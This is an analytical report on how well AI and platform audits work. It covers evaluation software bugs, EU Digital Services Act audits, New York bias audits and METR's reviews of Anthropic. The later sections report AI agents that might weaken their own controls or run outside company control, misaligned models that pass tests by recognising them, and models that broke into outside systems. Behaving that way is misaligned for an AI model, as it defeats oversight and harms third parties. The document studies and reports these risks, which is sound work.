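The scoring also failed in two other ways. In one, the software always listed the correct answers first, so a model that tended to pick the first option could get a perfect score. In the other, the software searched for two particular words among the model's 50 most likely next words, usually found neither, and defaulted to the more common answer. The researchers introduced this bug while fixing another and noticed it only because they looked at the individual scores.

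They then drew up a six-point check. A result passes only if:

- the changes reach the model and the software can read the answers
- the model does clearly better than a trivial strategy such as guessing on the original questions
- harmless changes move the score enough to allow a meaningful comparison
- the error margin keeps each original question together with its changed versions
- the report states whether the score ought to move
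- every repair comes with an inspection of the scores and a test that would catch the old bug

None of the ten combinations of model and question set could have passed all six points, because the last two points were still proposals. Two passed the numerical checks and had no other known problem. Of the other eight, three didn't suit the method, three relied on scoring that nobody had validated, and two failed a numerical check.

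This case study covers only two small open models and 200 questions from each set, and Li and colleagues don't claim that the results apply elsewhere. It can't show how common such bugs are in commercial audits, but it shows that broken software can produce a plausible number. A second firm that reran the same software would get the same number. A firm that wrote its own code might get a different one, and a client with both reports could not tell which to believe.

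Li and colleagues want auditors to publish a log of every bug they found, how they found it and how much it changed the results. Clients could ask for such a log today, though a log with no bugs may mean the auditor didn't look very hard.

### Two commercial auditors, one system

There appears to be no published study in which two commercial auditors independently audited the same AI system against the same criteria. Few audits exist that a second firm could repeat. Davis and colleagues reviewed audits of whole AI systems and found that more than 66% were concepts or proposals and that most had no external, independent auditor.

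The cases closest to a repeat audit all differ from one in some important way. PwC and Algorithm Audit used different data on DUO, and the two testers of Changi Airport's chatbot mostly looked for different risks. The firms that audit large online platforms under the same EU law mostly examine different platforms.

A proper study would change only the auditor, giving two firms the same version of the system, criteria, access and number of hours. The firms would have no contact, and each would submit its grades and evidence before seeing the other's. Testing laboratories already do something similar when they measure identical samples.

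Auditors can disagree because they gather different evidence or because they grade the same evidence differently, so the study should have two stages. In the first, each firm would gather its own evidence and give a verdict. In the second, both firms would grade the same file of evidence. If they agreed in the second stage but not in the first, their disagreement would come from what they had looked for, and better grading rules would not fix it.

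The systems should also include a good mix of likely passes and fails. If both firms pass 29 of 30 systems, they will agree almost perfectly, but the study will provide little evidence of how they handle a bad system.

The planted-fault experiment proposed earlier, with 20 faulty and 20 clean copies of ordinary applications, could also test whether two auditors reach the same result if two firms examined every copy. At 60 hours per audit, the work would double to 4,800 hours. If the firms agreed on 80% of the copies and chance agreement were 50%, kappa would be 0.6, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.35 to 0.85. That interval is narrow enough to distinguish good agreement from almost none, but too wide to distinguish good agreement from excellent.

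Because the researchers would know the right answers, they could also count the faults that both firms missed, but twenty faults are too few to show precisely how often this happens. If each firm missed 30% of them, the expected number of shared misses would be about two if the firms' errors were independent and between three and four if they were as correlated as those of Kohli's judges. To measure shared errors properly, the researchers would need several times as many faults and at least three firms, preferably using different AI tools.

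## What audits required by law have shown

The EU and New York City require certain companies to hire an outside auditor every year and publish the results. These audits are better evidence of ordinary practice than most pilots, because commercial firms conduct them on systems already in use. Nobody planted faults in those systems to test the auditors, but regulators and researchers have since examined some of the same companies and sometimes reached different conclusions.

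### How the EU's platform audits work

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) sets its strictest rules for platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, such as Facebook, TikTok and Google Search. Article 37 requires each of them to have an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor checks, among other things, whether people can report illegal content, whether users can adjust the recommender system (the software that picks what they see next), and whether advertisers can target people by their health or politics. The audit also covers how the company assesses and reduces "systemic risks", such as harm to children or elections. Some of these duties have little to do with AI, but services this large depend on AI to recommend content, deliver ads and moderate.

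The platform chooses and pays the auditor. Zornetta (2026) explains in *Beyond Self-Reporting* that the auditor must not have sold the platform other services in the previous 12 months, work for it for more than ten years in a row, or accept a fee that depends on the result. The platform must give the auditor access to its data, staff and premises. If the result is not fully positive, the platform has a month to write a report on how it will follow the auditor's recommendations, or to justify doing something else.

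The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2023) requires auditors to work to reasonable assurance, the higher of the two levels accountants use, and to rate compliance with each duty as "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Auditors must also assess "detection risk", the risk that they will miss a significant misstatement. This is close to the share of faults an audit misses, but auditors estimate it by judgement, and the regulation doesn't require them to check the estimate against known faults.

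The regulation also gives platforms some influence over the standard they have to meet, because auditors define their criteria using information from the platform, including its own benchmarks. Auditors must analyse evidence about algorithmic systems, but they only have to test those systems if they have "reasonable doubts" or think tests are necessary.

### Bad overall results, mostly good marks

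Nineteen services published their first audits in late 2024. EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of them, according to Albert's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* FTI Consulting, an American advisory firm, audited X, and Holistic AI audited Wikipedia. Every service except Wikipedia received a negative or qualified overall result.

The marks for individual duties look much better. In KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026), 72% were positive, 17% were positive with comments and 11% were negative. On systemic risk, which many consider the core of the law, Albert found that most marks were positive or positive with comments, and that only X received any negative ones.

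Both results can be true because a single negative mark makes the overall opinion negative. Suppose an auditor checks 80 duties, roughly the number that applies to several of these services, and each has an independent 11% chance of a negative mark. The chance of avoiding a negative overall opinion is 0.89^80, or about 1 in 11,000. Even if the chance of a negative mark were 1% per duty, 55% of services would get a negative overall opinion.

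Under the EU's rule, a platform that sends some confirmations late gets the same overall result as one that breaks a dozen important duties. Readers can therefore learn very little about a platform from the overall opinion, and the individual marks are more useful. The German grading schemes have the opposite problem, because an average can hide one terrible grade.

Sources differ on how many of the first 19 overall opinions were negative. KPMG's chart implies 16, but Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, an article that draws on KPMG's analysis, says that every report except Wikipedia's contained negative conclusions, which under the regulation would make 18 of the overall opinions negative.

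Auditors found many of the clearest faults where they had something definite to check. Zornetta reports that Zalando's auditors applied the company's own method to its internal data and got different numbers from those in its public transparency report. Booking.com's auditors found errors in the number of official orders the company said it had received about illegal or unsafe products. These findings show that auditors can report errors in a company's published figures even when that company pays them.

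Auditors had much less to check against when they assessed systemic risk. The law requires platforms to identify and reduce risks to public health or civic debate, but doesn't define how much risk is acceptable. Albert found that auditors mostly confirmed that a risk assessment existed, that someone had linked each risk to a countermeasure, and that the paperwork was in order. For example, platforms must do an extra assessment before launching a feature likely to have a critical impact on these risks. At least three auditors recommended clearer policies on when to do one, but none of the three identified a particular feature that should have had one.

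So the platforms earned their good marks on systemic risk mostly for their procedures. Those marks are weak evidence that the platforms' risks are low, for the same reason that an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is weak evidence about any one application.

### What the auditors tested

Auditors have to interpret a law before they can check compliance with it, but Holznagel, in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, found that EY largely left this to its client, Meta. EY agreed in its contract not to give opinions on legal interpretation, and its report made Meta responsible for defining ambiguous terms. For example, the DSA requires platforms to suspend users who "frequently" post manifestly illegal content. Facebook's definition of "frequently" starts at seven violations in a year, which lead to a 24-hour block in the country concerned. Holznagel calls this surprisingly friendly to offenders,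 but found no case in which EY rejected one of Meta's definitions.

Holznagel also found little sign of extensive testing. To check that Facebook confirms receipt when someone reports illegal content, EY inspected "a submission". Accountants can justify testing an automatic process only once if the software hasn't changed, since it should do the same thing every time, but platforms change constantly and treat users differently. Even if EY had picked its submission at random from all reports, one success would rule out only failure rates above 95%, at 95% confidence. An auditor could instead send a few hundred reports from different accounts and time the replies, as evaluators did under an earlier German law on online hate speech.

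In its report on YouTube, EY states that it expresses no opinion or assurance on the "design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems". KPMG's report on TikTok and Deloitte's on LinkedIn contain similar statements. EY did inspect code and documents to check whether YouTube's public description of its recommender was accurate, but an accurate description can't show whether the recommender pushes videos about eating disorders to teenagers.

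The closest comparison of methods comes from Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Checkbox*. They read four of the first reports and compared how the auditors had examined the same three duties:

| Duty | YouTube (EY) | Facebook and Instagram (EY) | TikTok (KPMG) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let users change how the platform recommends content | Compared recommendations before and after changing the settings | Checked that the settings existed and were easy to reach | Could not get enough evidence on whether the settings worked throughout the year |
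| Show no ads based on profiling to users who are known to be minors | Said it had validated how YouTube tells minors from adults, but gave no method or accuracy figure | Accepted the age that users state; Meta shows these minors no ads at all | Gave no opinion on the broader duty to protect minors, so age detection went unexamined |
| Allow no ad targeting based on sensitive data | Checked that advertisers can't select such data | Noted that advertisers are contractually responsible for their data | Tested that the system blocks ads containing banned keywords |

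The differences in the first row matter because a setting that exists but does nothing would pass the check EY used at Facebook and probably fail the one it used at YouTube. EY did both audits, so the choice of firm can't explain the difference. Campaigners had complained that Facebook's option to turn off profiling didn't stay on. According to Holznagel, EY did not mention this as a problem in its report.

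All the checks in the third row could miss indirect targeting. An advertiser who can't select "diabetes" may still be able to reach mostly diabetics by targeting people interested in glucose monitors and sugar-free recipes. To detect this, an auditor would have to look at who receives the ads.

Solarova and colleagues also noticed that TikTok's auditors gave TikTok its least favorable result when they admitted the limits of their evidence, while YouTube's auditors gave a positive mark without publishing any accuracy figures. If this is common, buyers and regulators could reward auditors for being vague. But four reports are too few to establish a pattern. The researchers also saw only the public versions, and the confidential annexes may describe more thorough tests.

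Auditors who rely on a platform's own explanations may also miss false ones. Solarova and colleagues cite a study of TikTok accounts that had never posted a comment. For 34% of the videos it showed these accounts, TikTok gave as a reason that they had commented on similar videos. An auditor who compared such explanations with TikTok's documents, without testing them on real or simulated accounts, might never have discovered that they were false.

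### A test with simulated users

Solarova and colleagues propose adding automated accounts that behave like users. To test the ban on profiling minors for advertising, they would create one group of accounts posing as 14- to 17-year-olds and another posing as 18- to 25-year-olds. Both groups would have the same mix of genders, EU countries and interests, such as gaming, beauty and fitness. Each account would build up a history by searching for and watching videos on its interest, then use the platform for up to an hour a day for 20 days. The researchers would count how many ads matched each account's interest. They would conclude that the platform was profiling minors if the minors' accounts did not see significantly fewer matching ads than the adults' accounts.

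The idea is good because it tests the platform's behavior rather than its documentation. It would also let auditors apply the same measure to every platform and repeat it after each major change. But the rule for reaching a verdict needs improvement.

Suppose 40% of the adults' ads match their interests and 30% of the minors' ads do. With 100 ads per group, the difference isn't statistically significant, so the auditor would conclude that the platform profiles minors. With 1,000 ads per group, the same difference is highly significant, and the platform would pass. A platform could fail because the auditor collected too little data. It could also pass if it profiled minors less than adults, even though the law bans profiling minors altogether.

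A better test would compare minors with other minors. Half of the teenage accounts could build up a history of gaming videos and the other half a history of beauty videos. Both halves would then watch the same new videos, so any difference in ads couldn't come from the video on the screen. If the gaming accounts still saw more gaming ads, the platform would almost certainly be using their history.

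Solarova and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Building the accounts takes technical skill, their behaviour is artificial, and earlier audits of this kind have been hard to replicate. The accounts also can't show whether a company trains its moderators or keeps its records properly, so ordinary auditors would still have to check those things. And an account registered as a 15-year-old's doesn't show how the platform treats the many children who claim to be 18.

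### X changes its auditor

X's first audit was much harsher than the others. FTI Consulting judged whether X had met its systemic risk duties even though the European Commission had opened an investigation of X in December 2023, partly over systemic risk. It gave X negative marks because X had not properly analysed how its recommender system, moderation, advertising and use of data affected the risks. X told FTI that it had assessed the data risks separately but never gave FTI that assessment. X also had a policy of leaving borderline posts up but showing them to fewer people. FTI criticised X for treating this policy only as a safeguard, when it could also create risks.

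X declined to follow these recommendations. According to Albert, X argued that the law was unclear, that the Commission was still investigating and that the Commission might disagree with FTI. For the second audit, X replaced FTI with BDO, a large accounting firm. BDO reached no conclusion on the duties under investigation. X's other marks were all "positive" or "positive with comments", according to KPMG's comparison.

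Albert suggests that X looked for a more deferential auditor. The timing fits, but only X knows its reasons. Two other cases show that a harsh auditor can find and keep clients under this law. AliExpress, the only other service in the first group to change auditors, moved from KPMG to FTI. Pornhub kept FTI after a negative mark on protecting minors and received another the following year (Scott and Jahangir, 2026, *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*). Still, nothing prevented X from dropping a harsh auditor, and the public got less information about X's most serious risks as a result.

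FTI was the most critical auditor of the first round, but it found that X complied with its duty to give researchers access to public data. The Commission had already accused X of breaking that duty, as Zornetta points out, and in December 2025 it fined X €120 million for breaches of transparency rules, including this one.

### Why auditors withhold opinions

BDO was following guidance from the European Contact Group, an association of large accounting firms to which EY, Deloitte and KPMG also belong. The group advises auditors that in many cases they should give no conclusion on a duty that the Commission is investigating. In the first round, EY withheld conclusions on 14 provisions for Facebook, and KPMG withheld them on six for TikTok. These provisions covered some of the most important questions about the platforms, including systemic risk and the protection of minors.

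The firms argue that they can't be confident enough to give an opinion because the Commission may hold important evidence against the platform that they haven't seen. Albert suspects they also fear legal or professional trouble if the Commission later contradicts them.

Holznagel replies that Article 37 requires auditors to assess compliance and makes no exception for investigations. Auditors could remove confidential details from the public version without skipping the work. EY also could not blame a lack of cooperation, since it reported that Facebook cooperated fully. FTI gave an opinion during an investigation when it audited X, which shows that auditors can do so.

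Holznagel has the better argument overall, because somebody else might always know more than the auditor, and an investigation is a reason to look harder. But the auditors have a point about positive opinions, since it would be reckless to declare with high confidence that a platform complies when the regulator probably has evidence that it doesn't. An auditor could still publish its tests and their results, give a negative opinion where its own evidence justifies one, and withhold only a positive opinion.

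The practice also makes it harder to find out how good the auditors are. A Commission decision on a duty provides something close to a known answer, which anyone could compare with the auditor's earlier opinion, as in the case of X's data access. If auditors stop giving opinions whenever the Commission investigates, most such comparisons become impossible. For example, KPMG gave no opinion on AliExpress's handling of systemic risk in the first round of audits. AliExpress has since received a €550 million fine over illegal, unsafe or counterfeit products, but there is no KPMG opinion to compare with that outcome.

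Auditors disagree about how ongoing investigations should affect an audit's overall opinion. KPMG reports that X received a negative overall opinion in the second round because of the number of ongoing investigations, although none of its individual marks was negative. Facebook and Instagram received no overall opinion for the same reason.

### The second and third rounds

The second round of audits, published in late 2025, covered 23 services. Nineteen received a negative overall opinion, Stripchat received a positive one, and Snapchat received a positive one with comments. Facebook and Instagram received no overall opinion. The share of individual marks that were negative fell from 11% to 6%.

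KPMG, which sells these audits, presents this as steady improvement. Some of the improvement is probably real, since companies had a year to fix what the first auditors found. But four of the services were new, X had a different auditor, and the percentages leave out the duties on which auditors withheld an opinion. If auditors withhold opinions on the duties where a platform is most likely to fail, the average improves even if the platform changes nothing.

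Wikipedia's results depended heavily on the method of counting. It was the only service without a negative mark in the first round and had the highest share of negative marks in the second. Wikipedia's auditor gave one mark for each article of the law, while most auditors marked each duty within an article. KPMG copied the article's mark to every duty in it, so one failure could count several times.

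One precise duty requires platforms to promptly tell people who report illegal content what the platform decided and how to challenge the decision. The share of negative marks on this duty rose from 15% to 43%. The duties on recommender systems received no negative marks in the second round, down from between 13% and 25% a year earlier. Platforms may have improved their recommender disclosures and neglected their notifications, or auditors may have changed what they looked at. Nobody can tell from the published marks alone how much each explanation contributed. If the second year's auditors also regraded a sample of the first year's evidence, readers could see how much of the change came from the grading.

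The third round of reports began to appear in late November 2026. Scott and Jahangir found that not all of them were out by 1 December, so no full count exists yet. The biggest change they describe is that most companies now compare their own measures with the guidelines on protecting minors that the Commission published in July 2025. Compact explains that, under these guidelines, asking users their age is no longer enough. The guidelines are not binding, but auditors can use them as a public standard in place of the company's own definition.

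Pornhub refused to verify the age of all its visitors, arguing that age checks would drive people to less safe sites and endanger the privacy of adults. Its auditor, FTI, rejected the argument and marked the company non-compliant on protecting minors. People can reasonably disagree about age checks, but FTI at least took a position on what the law requires, which EY had avoided doing in its audit of Facebook.

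Companies now discuss generative AI throughout their risk assessments. Google added the risk that people will turn to AI when thinking about suicide. X is under investigation over sexual images made with its Grok chatbot, but its assessment mostly described such images as a risk from AI tools elsewhere. An auditor who only checks that X has a documented assessment could accept this, but one who examines the substance would have to ask why the assessment largely omits Grok.

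The third round of audits also covers more duties, including commitments on disinformation that some platforms have signed. The European Commission is collecting evidence for its evaluation of the whole law, according to its *Commission seeks feedback on Digital Services Act*. It could use the evaluation to settle whether auditors may withhold opinions.

### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 is much narrower and specifies much more precisely what auditors must measure. The city began enforcing it in July 2023. An employer that uses an automated tool to help choose whom to hire or promote must have had the tool independently audited for bias within the past year. It must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

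The main figure in these audits is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most-selected group

Suppose a tool screens 700 applicants for interviews:

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 400 | 120 | 30% | 1.00 |
| Women | 300 | 72 | 24% | 0.80 |

The auditor repeats the calculation for racial and ethnic groups and for combinations such as Hispanic women. If the tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median.

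Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. American regulators have long used 0.8 as a rule of thumb for spotting possible discrimination, but an employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.5 can publish the figure and comply with the law. The employer might still lose a discrimination case under other laws.

Two auditors with the same data should calculate the same ratio, which can't be expected of two audits of systemic risk. But the ratio doesn't cover age or disability, and it can't show whether the tool picks people who do the job well. It can also be quite uncertain. In the example, the 95% confidence interval for women runs from about 0.62 to 1.03, so the tool might treat them much worse than men or no worse at all. The interval would usually be even wider for a small group such as Hispanic women.

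Under certain conditions, employers may also rely on an audit that combines data from several employers, which can hide large differences between them. Suppose two employers each have 500 male and 500 female applicants. If one employer's tool selects 40% of men and 20% of women, and the other's does the reverse, the combined ratio is exactly 1. Candidates at either employer would not learn from the published figure that the tool favours one sex where they applied.

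Few employers seem to publish an audit. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students look for the documents the law requires from 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Employers whose audits weren't found may not have broken the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers largely decide whether theirs does. An employer that says a recruiter always makes the final decision may conclude that it needs no audit.

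Nearly all the published ratios were above 0.8. The tools may be that fair, but an employer can also avoid publishing a bad result by dropping the tool or deciding that the law does not apply. The published audits are therefore weak evidence about hiring tools in general.

The city has done little to find employers who should have published an audit and didn't. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reviewed how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. The department had checked 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems, though some of these might turn out to be lawful.

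The department mostly waited for complaints, and it received only two in about two years, according to the Comptroller. Candidates rarely know that software rejected them, so they have little reason to complain. Those who tried might not have got through, because the city's helpline misdirected three-quarters of the Comptroller's test calls about these tools. The fine for a first violation is at most $500, which is probably less than an audit costs.

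The Comptroller's review measures compliance and enforcement more than the auditors' accuracy. The Comptroller's staff checked whether companies had published what the law requires, but did not recalculate the impact ratios from candidates' records. Readers can recalculate the ratios from the published summary, which must give the number of applicants and the selection rate for each group, but only someone with the employer's records can check whether those numbers are right.

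## Outside reviews of frontier AI companies

A bias auditor in New York needs one set of hiring records and can report a few ratios, but an auditor of a frontier AI company has to judge whether its models could cause a kind of catastrophe that has never happened. Much of the evidence is confidential, and some of the models aren't on sale. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, for example, describes the situation on 15 July, when the company used its most capable model, Model 2, only internally.

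An AI agent that a company uses internally to write code and work on safety research could weaken the systems meant to control it, and testing the company's products would not reveal this. Brundage and colleagues therefore want audits to cover misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI, whether or not a model is on the market. The auditor would check the company's claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice.

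For the worst risks, there is little best practice to compare with. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that no settled methods exist for measuring whether an AI system would try to escape human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on those tests. Cotra, who worked on an incident investigation by METR, a Californian non-profit, thinks most company claims are too vague to verify or disprove. She would rather outside teams spent their time producing new evidence, as scientists do.

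The biggest question is whether a company could lose control of its models. But companies also make smaller claims, such as that they monitor every agent working on their code. An auditor can check that claim today and would want to know if it were false.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit deserves. The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor has to take on trust.

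| Level | What the auditor relies on | Access | What the auditor can conclude | Feasible now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely what the company provides | Limited non-public information | Mainly how a particular system behaves | Yes, the peak of current practice |
| AAL-2 | Less on the company's statements | More non-public information, from across the company | How well the company as a whole manages its risks | A near-term goal for the leading companies |
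| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions again | Deeper again | The same, with more confidence | No |
| AAL-4 | Evidence that would expose a serious deception | Enough to test the company's honesty | That the company has not deceived the auditor about anything important | No |

The non-public information given to auditors could include the model's internals, training processes, records of how the company uses its computing power, minutes of decisions and interviews with staff. Some of this is very sensitive, so a few members of the audit team might read that part on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement.

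AAL-1 can reasonably be called the peak of current practice. Most outside assessments fall below it because they still use only public information and public products. Even an auditor with more access usually cannot find out what it wasn't shown.

Auditors cannot currently reach the top levels, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a company says it never runs its best model without monitoring. At AAL-1, an auditor could read the policy and test the monitoring software on examples from the company. At AAL-2, it could also interview engineers and compare the monitoring logs with records of computer use. To reach AAL-4, it would have to establish that no unmonitored copy ran on any of the company's chips, even if someone had falsified the records. That requires a complete account of the hardware from a source the company can't alter, which no auditor has. Brundage and colleagues want governments,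 philanthropists and AI companies to pay for research on such methods and for early trials at the leading companies.

They also want each audit to state the conditions under which its conclusions hold, and they want those conclusions to expire automatically when the conditions change. Deep reviews would cover things that change slowly, such as governance. Software would monitor the products for changes, and serious incidents would trigger extra reviews.

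### An auditor of auditors

To keep standards high, Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme for frontier auditors, with several tiers and separate endorsements for specialities. They want an "auditor of auditors" to oversee it. This would be a non-profit modelled on the American board that oversees the firms auditing listed companies. The government would have to approve its standards, and it could revoke a bad auditor's accreditation. California's new register can keep unregistered firms out of the market, but it isn't enough by itself to identify which registered firms do poor work.

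The paper proposes that AI companies, insurers, investors and philanthropists fund independent checks on the quality of audits and publish the results. This may be its most useful proposal, though it is the least noticed. The checks could include planting faults to see whether auditors find them and auditing the same work a second time, which ordinary accreditation does not do.

The paper's co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and AIUC, who would do some of the work it proposes, although the paper notes that co-authors don't necessarily endorse all of it. These staff know the practical obstacles better than most, but an overseer would need members with no stake in the market.

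### METR's reviews in 2026

Most of the public evidence on deeper reviews comes from METR. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot on AI agents inside the companies. METR assessed the risk of a "rogue deployment", in which agents operate outside the company's control.

METR (2026) judged what the agents could do from eight open-ended challenges, including hacking METR's own infrastructure and working out how to mimic sunlight, and from public information about how AI performs in real work. To judge what the agents might attempt, it plotted known incidents by how deceptive the agent was and how far it had knowingly exceeded the user's wishes. The review covered four companies in the same month, which makes it the closest thing so far to a common assessment of the industry, though only one auditor carried it out.

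METR has also reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Three of these reviews had different access and reached similar verdicts:

| Published | Subject | What METR saw | Verdict on the risk | Main criticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | Automated research, February report | The report and some non-public material | Very low | The evidence was inadequate |
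| 20 October 2026 | Misalignment, August report | The internal version of the report | Probably low | The report was far from adequate for ruling out misalignment |
| 5 November 2026 | Automated research, August report | The private report and extensive internal data | Low | The models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold |

In the review published in May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had relied on a poorly framed staff survey with too few people and coarse questions, and had counted a missing answer as a "no". On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a major field of research. A simple "pass" would not have shown the survey's flaws or METR's reliance on later evidence.

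**The October review.** Anthropic's case on misalignment, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers didn't intend, consists of eight linked claims. One is that severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic doesn't know about is "very unlikely". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists four arguments for this claim in its table of contents, drawn from earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the training process and an alignment assessment. Each argument supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

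Weak arguments can add up to a strong one, but only if they don't all fail in the same cases. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model is badly misaligned, and a sound model is four times as likely as a misaligned one to pass a given check. One pass lowers the chance of misalignment to 5.9%, and a second, independent pass lowers it to 1.5%. If every misaligned model that passes the first check also passes the second, the chance stays at 5.9%. A misaligned model that recognises tests could pass several checks this way, and Anthropic lists this awareness among the limitations of its case.

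In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment, which they describe as "relatively lightweight" because they had only the internal version of the report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but mainly because its models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of its safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

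The reviewers' reasoning matters as much as their conclusion, because a conclusion that depends on limited capabilities is no longer valid once those capabilities grow. Anthropic warns that capabilities might change suddenly with scale. The review covered models from July, and Anthropic had released newer ones by the time the review appeared in October. Under the rule that Brundage and colleagues propose, the conclusion would probably have lapsed by then.

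Jurkovic and colleagues were also not confident that their methods would detect a higher risk, which weakens their agreement as evidence. In the earlier example of 100 systems, a pass lowered the chance of a serious fault from 10% to 3.4%. If the audit had found only 30% of faults, a pass would have lowered it only to 7.6%.

Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions before publication. But Anthropic had left some examples out of the public version of its own report, and these led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

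**The November assessment.** METR had far more access for its next review, but readers got less of the evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the supporting evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove information that could speed up other developers. METR could disclose that redactions had happened, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

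The companion piece, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agrees that catastrophic risk was low in July but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the public and private versions of the report. Anthropic stated in the public version that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its central estimate in the private version was just below 2, which it thought more likely too high than too low, though it considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

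The public statement could be true and still mislead readers, so an auditor who checked only its accuracy would have passed it. METR noticed the problem because it could compare the two versions.

Nobody can yet check whether METR's verdicts on catastrophic risk are accurate. If the chance of a catastrophe were 0.1% in each of three periods, the chance of getting through all three without one would be 99.7%. If the risk were 1% per period, that chance would still be 97%. A year without a catastrophe therefore can't show whether METR was right to call the risk "low", and its reliability has to be judged on smaller matters that someone can check, such as the miscounted survey answer.

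### An incident that surfaced during preparations

Preparing for an outside review can itself uncover problems. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 test transcripts and disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into other organisations' real systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff collecting material for METR in August noticed that the search had missed a set of transcripts. Those transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January.

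Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. Its staff might have found the gap anyway, but an outsider's request for complete records gave them a reason to check for one. An auditor who had accepted the original 141,000 would have made the same mistake as the company.

### Whether companies change anything

An accurate finding doesn't protect anyone if the company ignores it. In the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, Casper, Singh and colleagues looked for public signs that companies had responded to evaluators' findings. They collected 449 evaluation reports from government institutes, universities and evaluation organisations, dating from March 2023 to August 2026, and identified 1,120 findings in them. Using the developers' own safety frameworks, they classed 211 of these findings as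 evidence of a credible safety hazard in an identifiable model or company.

Of the 211 findings, 179 met the study's criteria for a significant risk. For 154 of those (86%), the researchers found no specific and proportionate response from the company. Governments and other policymakers took up 40 of the 211 findings, only one of which led to binding action.

The study counted a company as responding to a finding only if it announced a specific fix, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, and credited the finding. The 86% of significant findings without a response therefore includes any faults that companies fixed without saying so. Companies acted on at least 14% of the significant findings, and the true share could be much higher. The study didn't test whether the announced fixes worked.

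Researchers could learn more by rerunning the original tests on the companies' current models. This wouldn't prove that the evaluation caused any improvement, but it would show which dangers remain. If companies had to respond to findings, as platforms do under the Digital Services Act, there would also be a record of their responses, which the Belfer Center researchers had to search for.

### Evaluators inside the company

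On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the AI industry to slow down. To check that it did, he proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. The evaluators would verify safety practices, report incidents and help assess training as well as finished models. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the proposal. Amodei compared the evaluators to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, and committed Anthropic to the idea without waiting for its competitors.

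A month later Anthropic put it into practice. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that six METR staff moved into the company and that it can't veto their conclusions. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) says they have company equipment, desks and internal tools, but Anthropic can still require redactions of certain sensitive material. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) adds that SecureBio and Accenture are also evaluators, and presents the arrangement alongside the company's pledge under the White House accord.

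The Cambridge mathematician Maurice Chiodo told Krywko that Amodei's view of the task was "extremely naive". Auditors who have a badge and a desk at the company socialise with its staff, make friends and find it harder to criticise the company. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, said this arrangement was likely to lead to "cultural capture".

The danger they describe is real, but auditors who stay outside see much less, as METR's October review shows. A better answer is to have different people gather the evidence and reach the verdict. ISO/IEC 42006 already requires someone other than the auditors to decide on a certificate. METR could likewise have colleagues who never worked at Anthropic write the final judgement, and rotate the six who did. Brundage and colleagues also want a waiting period before anyone moves between an AI company and an auditor, in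 either direction.

None of this would remove ties that already exist. Gyges cites METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with comparable ties might have to withdraw from an audit. METR's published criticisms show that it is willing to embarrass Anthropic to some degree, but outsiders can't tell what it might have written if its staff had fewer friends at the company.

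Amodei's proposal lets Anthropic redact material that is security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary, but not merely unfavourable findings. Chiodo thinks a company that reserves this right at the outset has "already lost the game". Edwards expects redaction decisions to be political and commercial.

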